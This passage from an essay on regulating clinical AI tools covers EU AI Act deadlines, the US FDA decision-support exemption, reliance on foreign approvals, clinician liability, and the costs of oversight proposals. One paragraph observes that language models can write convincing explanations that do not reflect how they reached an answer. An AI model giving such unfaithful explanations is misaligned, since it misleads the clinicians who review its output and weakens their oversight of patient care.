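A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged product from 2027 without these duties ever applying. The amendment also lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Organisations now have to take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, whereas previously they had to ensure that staff understood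 it well enough.

The delay may be sensible. The technical standards that companies need were late, and Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for the Act.

### The American exemption

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can determine whether the FDA regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies this condition. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

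A developer whose product qualifies doesn't need FDA clearance, so it doesn't have to show the agency that the product works in a particular population or that clinicians catch its errors.

The condition lets clinicians check the software, but they are unlikely to check it well. For the thrombosis patient, the screen could show a baseline risk of 5%, a risk ratio of 2 from a named trial, and the product, 10%. The clinician might notice that the 5% ignores last year's clot, and one who knows the drug well might object to the risk ratio, but most couldn't tell whether that ratio applies to this patient. In the experiments described earlier, showing clinicians an explanation also did little to stop wrong advice from misleading them.

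In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price expects medical schools to teach more about AI, but argues that automation bias will persist under pressure despite this training.

Language models make the condition harder to apply, because a model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also note that generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that nobody regulates as a medical tool, and that risk scores hospitals build for their own emergency departments often aren't regulated as medical tools either.

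The FDA has asked for views on generative AI in medical devices and received hundreds of comments from patients, care providers and companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants the agency to match its oversight to the risk.

### Countries that rely on foreign approval

WHO's guidance is advice to governments, so developers don't have to provide either kind of evidence until a country's own rules require it. Regulators with few staff often accept another country's approval instead of repeating the assessment. This saves a lot of work, but the foreign regulator assessed whether the product suited its own country's population.

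If a developer says its software is for hospitals in Germany and France, Article 10 doesn't require any data from Malawi. Buyers abroad have even less to rely on when an American product qualifies for the exemption, because it has no approval. They could easily mistake "complies with FDA rules" for "the FDA has checked it".

A small regulator could still ask the developer whether the product has been tested in a population like the one the regulator serves, and who reviewed its output in those tests. Asking takes little effort, since the developer should already have the answers. If the reviewers were all specialists, as in the Swedish breast screening trial, the results are weak evidence of how well the product would work in a clinic where a nurse does the reviewing.

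Copying the European wording would be less useful because a health post with one clinician can't always provide a competent overseer, even if the law requires one. The regulator therefore has to decide whether patients at such posts may receive an unreviewed recommendation.

### Who answers when the software is wrong

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a doctor who overrules the software on a thyroid nodule could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

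Legal liability can change a doctor's decision about a nodule even if the doctor judges the risk of cancer perfectly. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the chance of cancer is 3%, that a missed cancer does the patient 100 units of harm, and that a biopsy does 5. Leaving the nodule alone does 3 units of harm on average, so the patient is better off without the biopsy. But if a missed cancer also does the doctor 100 units of harm, through legal trouble, and a biopsy does the doctor only 1, then leaving the nodule alone does the doctor 3 units of harm on average, and the biopsy is safer for the doctor. Apparent automation bias may sometimes be a reasonable fear of being sued.

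According to Today Headline, a 2025 white paper from the University of York, the Improvement Academy in Bradford and the MPS Foundation warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", bearing all of the liability even when the software was a major cause of the harm. The MPS Foundation belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right.

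The white paper calls on governments to reform product liability before AI tools make recommendations. Until then, it says, the tools should provide only information, such as a risk score, which the clinicians in its research also preferred. This may clarify the doctor's legal position, but it does little for safety. The 10% risk of thrombosis is itself a risk score, and a doctor who trusts it will withhold a drug the patient may need.

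A good argument for human review, even when it doesn't catch errors, is that it makes someone accountable. If a named professional makes the decision, the patient knows whom to ask for reasons and whom to complain about, and the professional could lose their licence. ai@cam reports that people in its public dialogues consistently want humans to stay in control of decisions.

A clinician can also find out what the patient wants. Two patients might face the same 6% risk of a clot from a drug that prevents migraines. One will lose her job if she misses more work, while the other watched his father die of a clot. They could reasonably choose differently. Software can use these preferences once somebody enters them, but no statistical method can derive them from a trial, and many people discover what they prefer only by talking it over.

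Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, defend human review of diagnosis, triage and treatment partly as a safeguard against automation bias. This seems backwards, because automation bias is a weakness of the human reviewer. They also argue that a person can guard against unexpected behaviour by the model, which is a better reason, at least when the behaviour is odd enough to notice.

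There is a strong case for having a clinician make the decision with the patient, but a weak one for making the clinician guarantee that the software's number is correct. The right to appeal also has limits. A patient who asks for a second opinion may see another doctor who uses the same software and gets the same number, so the complaint has to reach someone who can examine the model.

It would be fairer to hold people responsible for the errors they could have prevented. The clinician would answer for ignoring last year's clot, the hospital for never comparing the system's predictions with outcomes, and the developer for choosing an effect measure without good reason. Real cases will be harder to settle, because one injury can have several causes and the patient may not be able to show which mattered. A court could make the hospital pay first and let it recover a share from the developer,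 so the patient could be compensated without having to understand the software.

### The proposals and what they would cost

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes in their *Lancet* viewpoint, as summarised by Pakenham-Walsh. Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in their deliberations, an approach the viewpoint calls *co-reasoning*. Communities would govern these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones. Legal responsibility would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

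Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes a different approach for generative tools. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose overseeing them much as we train and certify clinicians, with supervised practice and regular assessments. Google makes such tools, but the comparison with clinicians doesn't obviously favour it. Doctors who move to another country usually have to requalify, and by the same logic software should be reassessed when it is used in a new country.

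Bignami and colleagues propose matching the amount of human review to the harm an error could cause, which is similar to what Article 14 already requires.

None of these sources includes an estimate of what its proposal would cost a small health system, so here is a rough calculation for an imaginary network of ten clinics whose software produces 10,000 recommendations a year. The workloads are invented.

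| Arrangement | Assumed work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Brief review of everything | 10,000 cases at 2 minutes | 333 |
| Review matched to risk | 500 cases at 10 minutes, 2,000 at 2 minutes, the rest unreviewed | 150 |
| Supervised practice for each new version | 3 versions, 200 cases each, at 10 minutes | 100 |
| Community board | 9 members at 12 four-hour meetings, plus 200 hours preparing data | 632 |
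| Co-reasoning | 10,000 cases at 5 extra minutes | 833 |

*Review matched to risk* takes less than half the time of reviewing everything, and gives the dangerous cases five times as long. Somebody first has to sort the cases, though, and both the harm an error could do and the reviewer's chance of finding it matter. If harm were the only criterion, the thrombosis prediction would go into the top group, because a clot can kill, and a clinician would spend ten minutes on a number that can't be checked at the bedside. That time would be better spent on cases where the reviewer has a real chance of finding the mistake.

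Supervised practice seems to take little time because the network does it once for all ten clinics. If the clinics differ so much that each needs its own, the total rises to 1,000 hours. If supervisors find no serious errors in 200 cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1.5%. At 10,000 cases a year, that could still mean up to 150 serious errors annually, and the supervisors may have missed some in the 200 cases they checked.

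The community board's work would add up to about a third of a full-time job. The board could notice problems that don't appear in accuracy figures, such as software that keeps referring patients to a hospital they can't afford to reach. To detect errors of a few percentage points, it would depend on whoever analyses the data. Suspending the software can harm patients if the alternative is worse, so the board would need to compare outcomes with and without the software.

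Co-reasoning takes the most time, and a health post with only one clinical worker has nobody else to deliberate with.

*Institutional liability* costs money rather than time. Suppose one recommendation in 2,000 leads to an injury, and compensation averages €40,000. The network would pay for five injuries a year, or €200,000, which is €20 per recommendation. A single clinic with 1,000 recommendations a year would pay €20,000 a year on average, but it would need insurance because it would pay nothing in some years and €40,000 or more in others. Moving liability from the nurse to the clinic achieves little if the clinic consists of one nurse and a small stock of medicines. The reform would help such places mainly by making the developer pay for faults in the product, although the developer might then raise its prices or stop selling there.

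Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a report from a *JAMA* summit that calls for shared responsibility among developers, clinicians, regulators and patients, along with tracking systems like those used for drugs. Tracking would help small clinics most, because they can't do it alone. Shared responsibility needs more detail, since an injured patient has to know whom to claim against.

Rules for developers also affect what small health systems can buy. A study for the European Commission, cited by Bignami and colleagues, found that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €29,277 a year for one AI product, plus €16,800 to €23,000 for certification. A company that sells to 1,000 clinics could recover the yearly cost by charging each of them €29, while a local developer with ten clinics would have to charge each €2,928. Rules meant to ensure that software suits its patients could therefore drive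 out products built for one small population, unless a government or donor pays for their testing.
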